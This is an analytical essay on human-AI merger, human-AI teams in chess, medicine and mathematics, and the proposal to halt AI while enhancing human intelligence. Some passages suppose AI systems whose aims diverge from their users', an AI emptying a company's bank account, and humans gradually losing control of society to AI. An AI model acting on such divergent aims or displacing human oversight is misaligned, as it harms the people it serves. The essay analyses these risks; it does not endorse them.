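Electrical stimulation is still too crude to transfer aims to a person. *Aren't you worried about mind control?* (Kozai, 2026) compares it to a garbled message that reaches every office in a building and that nobody can understand. For now, an AI connected to a brain would influence its user mainly through words and pictures, as a chatbot already does.

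### Who controls the AI half?

Landymore reports in *Sam Altman Funding Biomedical Startup to Read Human Brain Using Sound Waves* that Altman has said he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond. OpenAI says in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it will work with Merge Labs on AI models. It expects brain interfaces to use AI that can "interpret intent" and cope with "limited and noisy signals".

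The noisier the signal, the more the AI has to guess. A standard rule of probability, Bayes' theorem, gives the odds that the user means A and not B:

final odds = starting odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose the user means A, and the brain signals favour A by three to one. If the AI started with odds of ten to one for B, it will still favour B by about three to one. Signals favouring A by a hundred to one would have led it to choose A. When signals are weak, whoever sets the starting odds has a large influence on what the merged pair does, and a company could change those odds for every user with one software update. The user might not notice, especially if B was something they could easily have wanted. Asking for confirmation would help, as it does for the man with the speech implant in Davis, but it would also use up some of the time that a faster link saves.

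Companies have already withdrawn technology that people had come to depend on. The American company Second Sight stopped supporting its artificial retinas while more than 350 blind people had them. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and some users protested that they had lost a friend. If close friendship with a chatbot is a form of merger, Altman's own company had ended it for these users, though it soon restored the model for paying customers.

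Users could get more control by running an AI on their own hardware, where nobody could alter it without their consent. That would protect them from the company's later decisions, though they would still depend on whoever had trained the AI.

If the AI's aims differ from the user's, merging moves the conflict inside one person. Mutual dependence might keep the two cooperating, as it does for Licklider's fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. But an AI can run on another computer without its user, while the user may become less able to manage without the AI. Other people would also find it harder to intervene. Auditors could treat a separate AI that emptied a company's bank account as an intruder, but if a merged finance director did it, they would have to work out whether the person or the AI had made the decision.

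### Would the merged person be the same person?

Even a peaceful merger might not preserve the person who chose it. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider imagines a shop that sells enhancements for the mind. Customers who keep replacing parts of their brains with chips may at some point end their own lives and leave someone else in their place.

Kurzweil answers that a person is a pattern, like the pattern water makes in a stream, and survives as long as the pattern continues. Schneider objects that major enhancements are supposed to change the pattern, so Kurzweil needs to explain which changes a person can survive. Her second objection is that a computer could run two copies of the same pattern. The copies would be separate individuals and couldn't both be the original, so having the same pattern can't be enough for a person to survive. Schneider adds that nobody knows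 whether chips can support consciousness. If they can't, someone who replaced enough of their brain would stop having experiences, even if they still behaved normally.

The usual reply is that people survive gradual change. The body replaces most of the molecules in a brain over a lifetime, and a woman of seventy has few of the beliefs she held at seven. If she replaced one small part of her brain each month, no month would seem to be the one in which she died. But the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't prove that she survives, because dementia is also gradual and can leave very little of a person.

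The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a better defence in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters in survival is the continuity of memories, intentions and character, and that this comes in degrees. A modest merger would preserve nearly all of that continuity, but Kurzweil's millionfold expansion might preserve much less, even if every step were small.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers give another reply in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of everything he needs to remember. He consults it as readily as other people consult their memories, so Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of his mind. If they are right, minds already extend beyond the skull, and adding an AI need not end anyone's life.

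This works well for devices that add to a brain and leave it intact, as Merge Labs intends, but it doesn't answer Schneider's worry about replacement. An AI also differs from Otto's notebook, which has no aims and contains only what he wrote. An AI produces its own entries, and its maker can rewrite them. If the AI is part of the user's mind, a company that updates it without permission has interfered with that person's mind.

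### The charge of extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres argues that even a successful merger would end *Homo sapiens*. Torres reasons that an artificial superintelligence can't become a biological human, so people can merge with it only by becoming digital, which would make them a different species. In Truthdig, Torres calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist", someone who wants posthumans to replace humanity. Torres points out that Altman said he would "love" to have his brain uploaded to the cloud, and that in 2018 he signed up with Nectome, a start-up, to have his brain digitised when he dies.

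The charge is fair if merger means uploading everyone. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct even if the copies survived, and if Schneider is right, the copies might not be the people who chose to upload. But Altman called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge, and his essay also counts electrodes and chatbots as merging. Someone with an ultrasound device on their brain is still human and can have human children. Members of a team can also belong to different species, as a shepherd and a dog do. Altman invites the misreading, though, by describing the problem as a contest between species.

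Torres's argument is harder to answer on whether people would have a free choice. If a population changed slowly because each generation wanted to, the process would resemble ordinary cultural change, even if few unmodified humans remained at the end. But Torres expects that people who refused to merge, or couldn't, would be enslaved and then die out. Altman did not say that about individuals who refuse. But apart from humanity destroying itself first, the only alternative to a successful merge that he mentions is for people to create digital intelligence and "then fade into an evolutionary tree branch". His essay offers no plan for protecting anyone who would rather stay as they are.

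## Human-AI teams in chess, work and mathematics

By Altman's loose definition, anyone who works closely with a chatbot has already begun to merge with AI. These teams need no surgery, so researchers can already measure what the person adds. The team is better compared with the AI alone than with the person alone, because the AI may be doing all the useful work. In chess, people improved computers' play for roughly fifteen years and then no longer did. In other fields, whether the person helps depends mostly on whether the AI is already better than the person. In mathematics, some recent proofs needed a human idea, while others needed little more than someone to choose the problem.

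### Fifteen years of centaur chess

In May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. He then proposed that people and computers play as partners, and in June 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a chess program. Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, but this match ended 3–3. The programs caught tactical mistakes for both players, which cancelled one of Kasparov's main advantages.

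People came to call a team of a human and a chess program a centaur. In 2005 the German company ChessBase hosted a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any combination of people and programs. Several grandmasters entered, but two American amateurs won, largely because they were good at running several programs and comparing the results. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good working method could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse method.

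Measurements from that period are less favorable to the humans. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used a 2013 chess engine to grade 850 performances by freestyle teams and about as many by engines playing alone, all from 2005 to 2008. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he reports that the teams chose the move that the grading engine rated best far more often than the engines did, taking 85 of the top 100 places on that measure. But the teams did slightly worse than the engines when he ranked performances by the average size of mistakes.

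The comparison was somewhat unfair to the teams, because many of the best engine performances came from matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves. The teams had 60 to 90 minutes for a game, plus a few seconds for each move. The teams probably had an edge at equal speed, but some extra thinking time may have been enough for the computer to match them.

That edge soon disappeared. In 2008 a person with a computer generally beat a computer alone in a 90-minute game, according to the economist Tyler Cowen, whose view is summarised in Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages*. The person could save computing time by ruling out unpromising moves, and could compare programs. By 2013 he thought this was increasingly untrue. In 2017 an engine won a large freestyle tournament and the best centaur came third. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess”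 is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program had by then taken over the human's last important job, choosing which engine to trust.

People still play correspondence chess, in which they have days for each move and may consult engines. A participant in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, counted 126 draws and no wins in a world championship that began in 2022. A qualifying event in 2024 had 136 draws and one win. The humans may still have added something, since even a helpful partner can't win if both sides play almost perfectly. But the one win came from a blunder outside the engine's top five moves, so a person presumably chose it.

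In *Gwern about centaurs*, Gwern claims that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years. Chess teams lasted 15 years, from the León match to Cowen's verdict, which is as long as Licklider allowed for using his symbiosis. A commenter objected that chess has fixed rules, limited options and no hidden information, unlike most human activities. Gwern replied that Kasparov and Cowen had been happy to generalise from chess when it favoured teams. That is a fair complaint about them, but the commenter is right that chess alone can't show how long people will be useful elsewhere.

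### Experiments outside chess

The largest review of such teams is already a historical document. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The averages hide large differences:

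| Results included | Team compared with the better of person and AI (SDs) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying inspiration and the AI filling in routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each gave a complete answer, and the person then made the final choice. People who were worse than the AI at the task also seem to have been worse at judging when to overrule it. Telling participants how confident the AI was, or why it reached its answer,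 made no clear difference.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. A typical participant made about 30 decisions in one session and never found out which were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the review included conditions with such feedback. When people got explanations of the AI's answers, teams did about 0.3 standard deviations better than the stronger partner alone if people also got feedback, and about 0.3 worse if they didn't.

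This is a plausible explanation for part of the loss, but the evidence is weak. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Learning an AI's weaknesses is also less useful when a new model, with different weaknesses, replaces it every few months.

Trials with language models have produced a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could consult a language model and 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors, so the doctors with access missed most of the possible improvement.

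A better procedure helped in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial from 2025. In it, 70 clinicians and a customised GPT system each made a diagnosis independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% when they used traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The gap between the AI and the teams could have been due to chance, but there is no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI's score. Today's models are much stronger than those used in either trial.

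AI advice tends to help the least skilled people most. In a 2026 study of stroke care, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, AI advice raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists. Gains among experts were too small to distinguish from chance. The computer narrowed the gap between people, as it did in the match between Kasparov and Topalov. The non-specialists' improvement doesn't mean they contributed anything that the AI lacked.

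### When a reviewer helps

Companies and regulators often want a person to check an AI's answers before anyone acts on them. Whether this improves accuracy depends on three numbers. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, and the reviewer fixes a share c of its errors but spoils a share w of its right answers. The team's accuracy is the right answers that survive plus the errors that the reviewer fixes:

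team accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

The team beats the AI alone only if this is greater than a. Subtracting a from both sides leaves (1 − a)c − aw > 0, or

c/w > a/(1 − a)

The next table shows this calculation for three levels of AI accuracy. The last column is for a hypothetical reviewer who fixes 30% of errors and spoils 5% of right answers, a ratio of 6.

| AI accuracy (a) | Ratio c/w needed | Team accuracy with this reviewer |
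|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 75.5% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 88.5% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 94.4% |

The same reviewer improves a mediocre AI's answers and makes a very good AI's answers much worse. An AI with 99% accuracy makes 100 errors on 10,000 questions. The reviewer fixes 30 of them but changes 495 correct answers to wrong ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one experiment in which a human-AI team was more accurate than the AI alone and another in which it was less accurate. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both, so to improve on it, the share of its errors that people fixed had to be more than 2.7 times the share of its right answers that they spoiled. On identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team reached 90%. To gain those 17 points over the AI, people must have fixed at least 63% of its errors. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the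 time, barely better than guessing, and the team fell to 69%, so people must have spoiled at least 5.5% of the AI's right answers.

A smarter reviewer would fix more of an AI's errors and spoil fewer of its right answers, so enhancement could keep people useful for longer. But a reviewer helps only if the share of errors they fix is large enough relative to the share of right answers they spoil. The ratio they need rises elevenfold when the AI's accuracy improves from 90% to 99%. The remaining errors are also likely to be subtle and therefore harder to find.

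People can still help a very accurate AI if they review only its doubtful answers. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time overall, but flags 2% of its answers as doubtful, and only 70% of those are right. The reviewer from the table would raise accuracy on the flagged answers to 75.5% and leave the rest alone. The overall error rate would fall slightly, from 1% to 0.89%. The gain depends on the AI flagging the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

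Review can also be worthwhile when some mistakes are much worse than others. If an uncaught error does 20 times as much harm as a spoiled right answer, the required ratio at 99% accuracy falls from 99 to about 5. This might apply to a doctor who can cancel an operation the AI recommends, if a needless operation does much more harm than a delay.

### Losing the skill to review

Relying on AI can also make people worse reviewers. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence of this in 2025 from four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Before then, the clinics' experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Within a few months, the rate in examinations without AI had fallen to 22.4%. However, the study compared different patients before and after the change, so differences in the patients or in workload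 could explain part of the drop.

Randomised experiments are stronger evidence, though most involve people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some Turkish high-school students a chatbot for practising mathematics. It raised their practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who worked with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz on the library afterwards, while those who worked without one averaged 67%.

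Losing a skill may not matter if a machine can always do the job better. Few people regret being slower at long division than their grandparents were. The loss matters much more when the person's remaining job is to catch the machine's mistakes, because the reviewer then fixes fewer errors just as better AI raises the ratio they need. One remedy is to have people do some cases without help, as pilots practise flying by hand. But this means accepting worse results on those cases, or paying for practice that produces no usable work.

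### Who did what in mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of what people add to human-AI teams because computers can now check many proofs. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, the argument is almost certainly right, and a person who tried to correct it would nearly always make it worse. People still need to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Their other possible contributions are choosing the problem, supplying ideas and explaining the proof.

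The most balanced collaboration among recent examples is *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026), in which the author posed the question and contributed ideas while OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra did most of the proving. A minimum cut is the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. The author wanted to know how few measurements of the network are needed to prove that a cut is minimum, and already had a proof for networks in which every point is linked to every other. Astra extended the proof to all networks and invented a useful tool. The author suggested combining that tool with an existing method, and Astra then found an argument that gave a much better result.

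Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had a comparable role in the most famous proof of the year, that of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of proving it with the company's model, Claude. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler "toy setting" and found where to apply them in the full problem. From then on, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." One of Claude's many suggestions was about how long a chain of mathematical constructions should be, and Alpöge expected the answer to astonish other mathematicians.

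Alpöge's timeline for the work covers less than six weeks. He credits himself with the approach and Claude with much of what made it succeed, but one participant's account isn't enough to settle whether Claude would have found the approach without him. People did almost none of the detailed checking. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Reading that code nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months.

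People contributed much less to the discovery in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted on 23 November. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight, such as length. For decades, researchers had wanted a method that always finds one in time proportional to the number of links, without making random choices. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on the problem. Khanna and his co-authors write that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the proof, then simplify and clarify it.

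That was still worth doing, because people can build on a result when they can follow an explanation of it. By the end of November, Zadeh (2026) had adapted part of their method in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Another researcher had already shown that 944 comparisons per link were always enough, and Zadeh reduced this to fewer than six. Many AI proofs lack such an explanation. Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October, almost nobody had understood any of them. Moshkovitz, who had worked on one of the problems for years, told him the proof read as if someone on psychedelics had written it.

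People can sometimes contribute even less. In August, Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean over eleven days. Humans wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities, but Anthropic reports that they "wrote no mathematics". The work was more checking and translation than discovery, since Andrew Wiles and other mathematicians had supplied the original ideas decades earlier.

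### Authors who may not understand their papers

If people contribute so little, they can publish results they don't understand. The organisers of the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed their rules for 2027 because of this. In *Explaining the New Policies*, they worry that authors will be unable to answer basic questions about their own talks. The organisers also feared receiving many more submissions. The two previous conferences each received about 800; they expected up to 1,600 for 2027, and the STOC list now has 1,665.

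STOC allows everyone to use AI, including reviewers. But nobody may submit more than five papers, all submissions are public, and each must disclose any substantial use of AI. Every listed author must be human and take responsibility for the work. An author must record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the paper, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

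The video is a reasonable test of whether an author can explain a result, although someone could prepare a convincing talk with an AI's help and still miss a flaw in the proof. It doesn't test whether the author had any of the ideas. The organisers, who call the rules experiments, evidently accept that AI may have found the result and want at least one person who can pass it on.

### What depends on ability and what on authority

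A common reply to this evidence is that people will still supply goals, judgement and accountability, however good AI becomes. Some of these contributions depend on skill, and others only on a right that other people respect.

Setting goals involves both the right to decide and the skill to choose well. A homeowner can decide what kind of house to build even though the architect knows far more about houses, and a better architect would not weaken that right. But choosing a promising research problem takes skill in judging which questions matter and which are ready to be solved. AI may come to do this better too. In August, while attempting the Riemann hypothesis, Claude produced a different advance on the distribution of primes, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product of the original request.

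Judgement depends mostly on ability, so the reviewer formula applies to it. A doctor who is worse than an AI at judging diagnoses adds nothing by having the final say, unless the doctor knows something the AI doesn't. Questions about what a person values are different. A patient's choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one can't be wrong in the way a diagnosis can, though an AI might predict which choice the patient would later regret.

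Accountability depends on institutions with the authority to decide whom to hold responsible. The computing conference FAccT now allows AI to write parts of a paper, but *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) holds human authors fully responsible and bars AI systems from being authors. Such rules make sense because a person can lose a job or a reputation, which gives them a motive to be careful that a company can't simply program into a model.

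But holding someone responsible improves the work only if that person can tell good work from bad. *Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) describes help from three AI models and states that the authors checked every algorithm and proof and "take full responsibility". If they had been unable to check the work, the same statement would only have given readers someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

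People can keep the authority to make decisions even when others could make them better. Patients can refuse operations that every doctor recommends, and voters can dismiss ministers who know more about policy than they do. These rights require only that hospitals, courts and governments keep enforcing them. If those institutions also came to rely on AI for most of their decisions, people could gradually lose control of society while keeping every formal right to direct it.

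## The proposal to halt AI and make people smarter first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a co-founder and the president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want governments to stop the development of the most advanced AI everywhere. Scientists would use the time to raise human intelligence until some people can solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody alive can reliably recognise an AI's mistakes in alignment work, and a reviewer who can't do that adds nothing. Enhancement would almost certainly come too late without a halt. Its value if there is one depends on how many of the smarter people would make AI safe and how many would build it.

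### The plan

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the plan in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Governments would first close the leading AI companies. Biotechnologists would then gradually raise the intelligence of visibly altruistic people. A large group of these people would work on alignment for years or decades before anyone built a superintelligence.

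Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is possible, but they worry that researchers who believe they have solved it will be wrong, much as alchemists were wrong about turning lead into gold. The alchemists' errors did little harm, but a mistake about a superintelligence could kill everyone, so researchers would have to get their theory right on the first try, as Einstein did when he worked out general relativity from very little evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares think people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might manage this. Such people would still make mistakes, but they would notice when they were rationalising and know how far to trust their own ideas.

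This claim is about judgement as much as intelligence, and it has little historical support. Isaac Newton was one of the most capable scientists ever, yet he spent decades on alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that Newton was still slightly below the level they have in mind, but nobody has met a person at that level.

Their other main premise is that humans come "pre-aligned". Enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, and the smartest humans already share the ordinary person's basic concern for others. Making a person smarter therefore starts from roughly the right aims, whereas an AI that sounds friendly may have quite different motives.

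Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the plan can't work during an AI race, because even people much smarter than Einstein couldn't solve alignment in six years while companies rushed to build a superintelligence without it. They are also unsure that enhancement would work, and they admit that they aren't experts in biotechnology. They call the plan the most promising of several that deserve funding during a halt, and invite people who dislike it to support the halt anyway.

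MIRI reported in 2024 that both men thought humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its current level of ability, though their colleagues varied in how much hope they had in enhancement. MIRI gave uploading, also called whole brain emulation, as an example of enhancement. tsvibt considers uploading much riskier than genetics. A half-finished brain simulation could itself be a major step towards dangerous AI, and engineers might distort the person's values by filling gaps in the copy through trial and error.

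A comment under MIRI's update quotes Yudkowsky as doubting that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would be enough without enhancement. He blames a civilisation and an academic bureaucracy that can't tell real alignment research from bogus work. But if that is the obstacle, brilliant researchers alone would not remove it, because they would still have to persuade governments and companies that their solution was the real one.

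### Seven standard deviations

tsvibt agrees with most of this. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't say what IQ lies one or two steps beyond Einstein, while tsvibt has a definite target of seven standard deviations above average. The target is no higher because further changes to the way humans develop would add unnecessary risk.

tsvibt sees much less value in developing methods that add under one standard deviation. One reason is how little they do at the top of the range. Suppose a share u of the population uses a method, and people above some high IQ become r times as common among its users. The whole population then has this many times as many of them as before:

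1 − u + ur

About one person in 32,000 has an IQ above 160. A method that raised IQ by half a standard deviation would make such people about 7.3 times as common among its users. If a random tenth of the population used it, the whole population would have 1.6 times as many of them as before. A method that raised IQ by three standard deviations would make them about 5,000 times as common among its users, so the population would have about 51 times as many even if only 1% of people used it.

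The comparison favours strong methods only if a few exceptional minds matter more than many good ones. tsvibt believes they do, but marks the claim "citation needed".

Weak methods may not be much easier to develop, either. Stimulants and better sleep improve alertness more than general intelligence, and their effects don't keep adding up. A method that did raise general intelligence could probably be extended, just as embryo selection could lead to chromosome selection. A commenter on *New cause area* pointed to a charity that prevents lead poisoning for less than $1 per IQ point. tsvibt welcomed the example but replied that the same lead can be removed only once, and that humanity particularly needs more exceptionally intelligent people.

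A small, widespread gain in intelligence might even help AI capabilities more than alignment. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), tsvibt suggests that capabilities research benefits from many moderately clever people, who can run experiments in parallel and combine their results, while alignment benefits mainly from a few extremely clever ones. If so, it is unfortunate that weak genetic methods are likely to mature before strong ones. Companies already sell the weak methods, and their customers' children could become useful recruits for AI companies long before anyone reached the level that tsvibt thinks alignment needs.

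### The timing problem

A child conceived in 2030 would finish university in the early 2050s and start research around 2055. Yudkowsky and Soares want such people to have years or decades to work on alignment, so they might solve it between 2060 and 2080. An unusually gifted child might start five years earlier, but that would change the estimate only slightly.

Even 2030 is optimistic, because nobody can yet produce genetically enhanced children. In January 2026 tsvibt guessed that spending $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic methods technically possible within five to ten years. A sceptical commenter expected that a lightly modified generation would first have to reach adulthood in good health. The commenter's admittedly wild guess was that substantial gains were about 50 years away.

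Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They define this as an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They made the forecast after the research group METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligence could arrive in 2027.

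The plan's own supporters don't expect to have much more time. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says its staff would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026) quotes Soares as saying there is a more than 50% chance that humanity doesn't have ten years left. On that forecast, the children would probably die before they were old enough for secondary school.

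Enhancing adults would avoid the wait, and tsvibt would consider switching to this approach if someone funded a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. But nobody knows what would make an adult brain much more intelligent, so researchers would have to try one intervention after another and wait months or years for each result. Geneticists can instead learn from the natural differences among people already alive. In *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a guide for grant applicants in this field, tsvibt still favours the genetic route but acknowledges that it can benefit only future children.

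tsvibt's main reply on timing is that nobody should be more than 80% sure of superintelligence within 15 years. Today's systems, on this view, learned most of their skills by imitating human work, and they still need far more examples than people do and are worse at inventing new concepts. This was a stronger argument before 2026. An AI that generates the main ideas for a fast spanning-tree algorithm, a problem that experts had failed to solve for decades, has done more than imitate. The gap in learning efficiency may still matter, though it hasn't stopped progress so far.

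Even someone who expects AI soon has some reason to prepare for being wrong. tsvibt argues that finding a way out of the danger in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk of extinction by about a percentage point, even if AI is more likely than not within 15 years. To check this, let h be the chance each year that someone builds an unaligned superintelligence, given that nobody has yet. If it would kill everyone, and enhanced people would end the danger once they were ready, a ten-year speed-up reduces the risk by

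(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

| Yearly chance (h) | Median wait | Chance of none by the end of 2055 | Risk reduction from the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 75% | 6.4 percentage points |
| 5% | 14 years | 23% | 5.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 7 years | 5% | 1.0 percentage point |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.2% | 0.01 percentage points |

tsvibt's arithmetic holds for the middle rows but fails for the last, which is closer to current forecasts. Uncertainty rescues part of it. Someone who gives 90% to the last row and 10% to the first should expect the speed-up to reduce the risk by about 0.65 points, nearly all of it from the slow case. That is a lot for a risk of extinction. But the figure assumes that the enhanced people would certainly succeed, and if their chance were one in five, it would fall to 0.13.

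A halt would improve the odds of safety far more than a faster genetics programme. Cutting the yearly chance of catastrophe from 10% to 1% raises the odds of reaching 2056 safely from 5% to 75%. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's order of halting AI first and then using the time for enhancement, which is a reasonable use of it, because enhancement without a halt would be a very poor substitute.

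### Who would benefit from more talent?

More intelligent people could also build dangerous AI sooner. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt collects every reason to fear this, including some tsvibt does not believe. tsvibt distinguishes large-scale AI research, which takes ideas that already work and runs them in expensive data centres, from blue-sky research, which looks for new ideas and may need only an ordinary computer.

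Large-scale research attracts talent with money and status. Enhanced children who grew up hearing that AI is dangerous would also hear how well AI companies pay, and many talented people already take these jobs despite the warnings. Companies might also hurry to finish before the enhanced generation could replace or restrain them. These are good reasons not to pursue enhancement during an AI race. Most of them would not apply under an effective halt, because there would be no legal AI company to join and inspectors could look for the chips and electricity an illegal one would need.

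Blue-sky research is a more serious problem because a halt would barely affect it. Regulators would struggle to detect a few people thinking about algorithms, or even to define what they should ban. This research depends on difficult ideas, so exceptionally intelligent people would speed it up more than they would most other work, and many of them might find it appealing. If they discovered how to build a superintelligence on cheap hardware, controls on data centres would no longer be enough to maintain the halt, so the enhancement programme could reduce the time it has to work.

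A commenter under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* argues that geniuses have so far done more to advance dangerous AI than to make it safe, and that having more of them would speed up everything, so humanity would reach the same bad result sooner. The commenter was playing devil's advocate for about a quarter of the argument, but this simple model is a useful starting point.

Suppose that, under a ban on large training runs, blue-sky researchers are 50 years from a superintelligence that runs on ordinary computers, and alignment researchers are 100 years from a solution. When the first enhanced researchers start work 30 years from now, 20 years of blue-sky research and 70 years of alignment research remain. If they speed up both tenfold, the dangerous AI arrives after two years and the solution after seven. For the solution to arrive first, they would have to speed up alignment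 research more than 3.5 times as much as blue-sky research.

tsvibt suspects that the ratio would naturally go the other way. People who build AI can test an idea at once and combine it with others. Alignment researchers often discover only that another approach fails, and their most important problems may not appear until a superintelligence exists. Alignment may also depend more on patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own reasoning, which IQ tests measure poorly.

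The model gives a stronger case for enhancement if Yudkowsky is right that ordinary researchers would never solve alignment. Without enhancement, humanity would then lose whenever the halt failed, whereas enhanced researchers might solve alignment in time. Someone who thinks ordinary researchers are making steady progress has much less reason to take the gamble.

Regulators could also fall behind. Making a law requires explaining the danger, negotiating, and giving politicians time to absorb it, and a few brilliant young people would not speed this up much. tsvibt compares this to tax evasion, where rules can fail once evaders become skilful enough. Political conflict over enhancement could make the problem worse by distracting governments from AI.

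tsvibt's answer, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, is that widely available enhancement would also strengthen the majority who want dangerous research controlled. That might be true eventually. But the first enhanced adults would be in their twenties, while most voters and ministers would have grown up without enhancement. Governments could hire some of the new talent, as tax authorities hire clever accountants, though they would have to compete for it.

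### Reasons to expect less risk

tsvibt's general case begins with what Bostrom and others call the reversal test. If making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk from AI, and today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. The weak point is the first premise. A world with fewer brilliant mathematicians and engineers would probably take longer to build a superintelligence, so lower intelligence might well have reduced this particular risk.

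A better argument is that good results take more understanding than bad ones, just as operating on a patient takes more skill than wounding one. Someone trying to build a superintelligence can learn from many failed attempts, while someone trying to align one may get only one chance. tsvibt infers that extra intelligence helps the careful side more. This is the best reason to think that enhancement could favour alignment despite the field's other disadvantages, though it assumes that the careful people finish first.

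Smarter researchers might also see the danger of building superintelligence and stop. tsvibt compares them to someone who understands viruses and so recoils from a used needle, even though the viruses can't be seen. If many obviously brilliant people refused to build superintelligence, their less able colleagues would find it harder to dismiss the warnings as ignorance.

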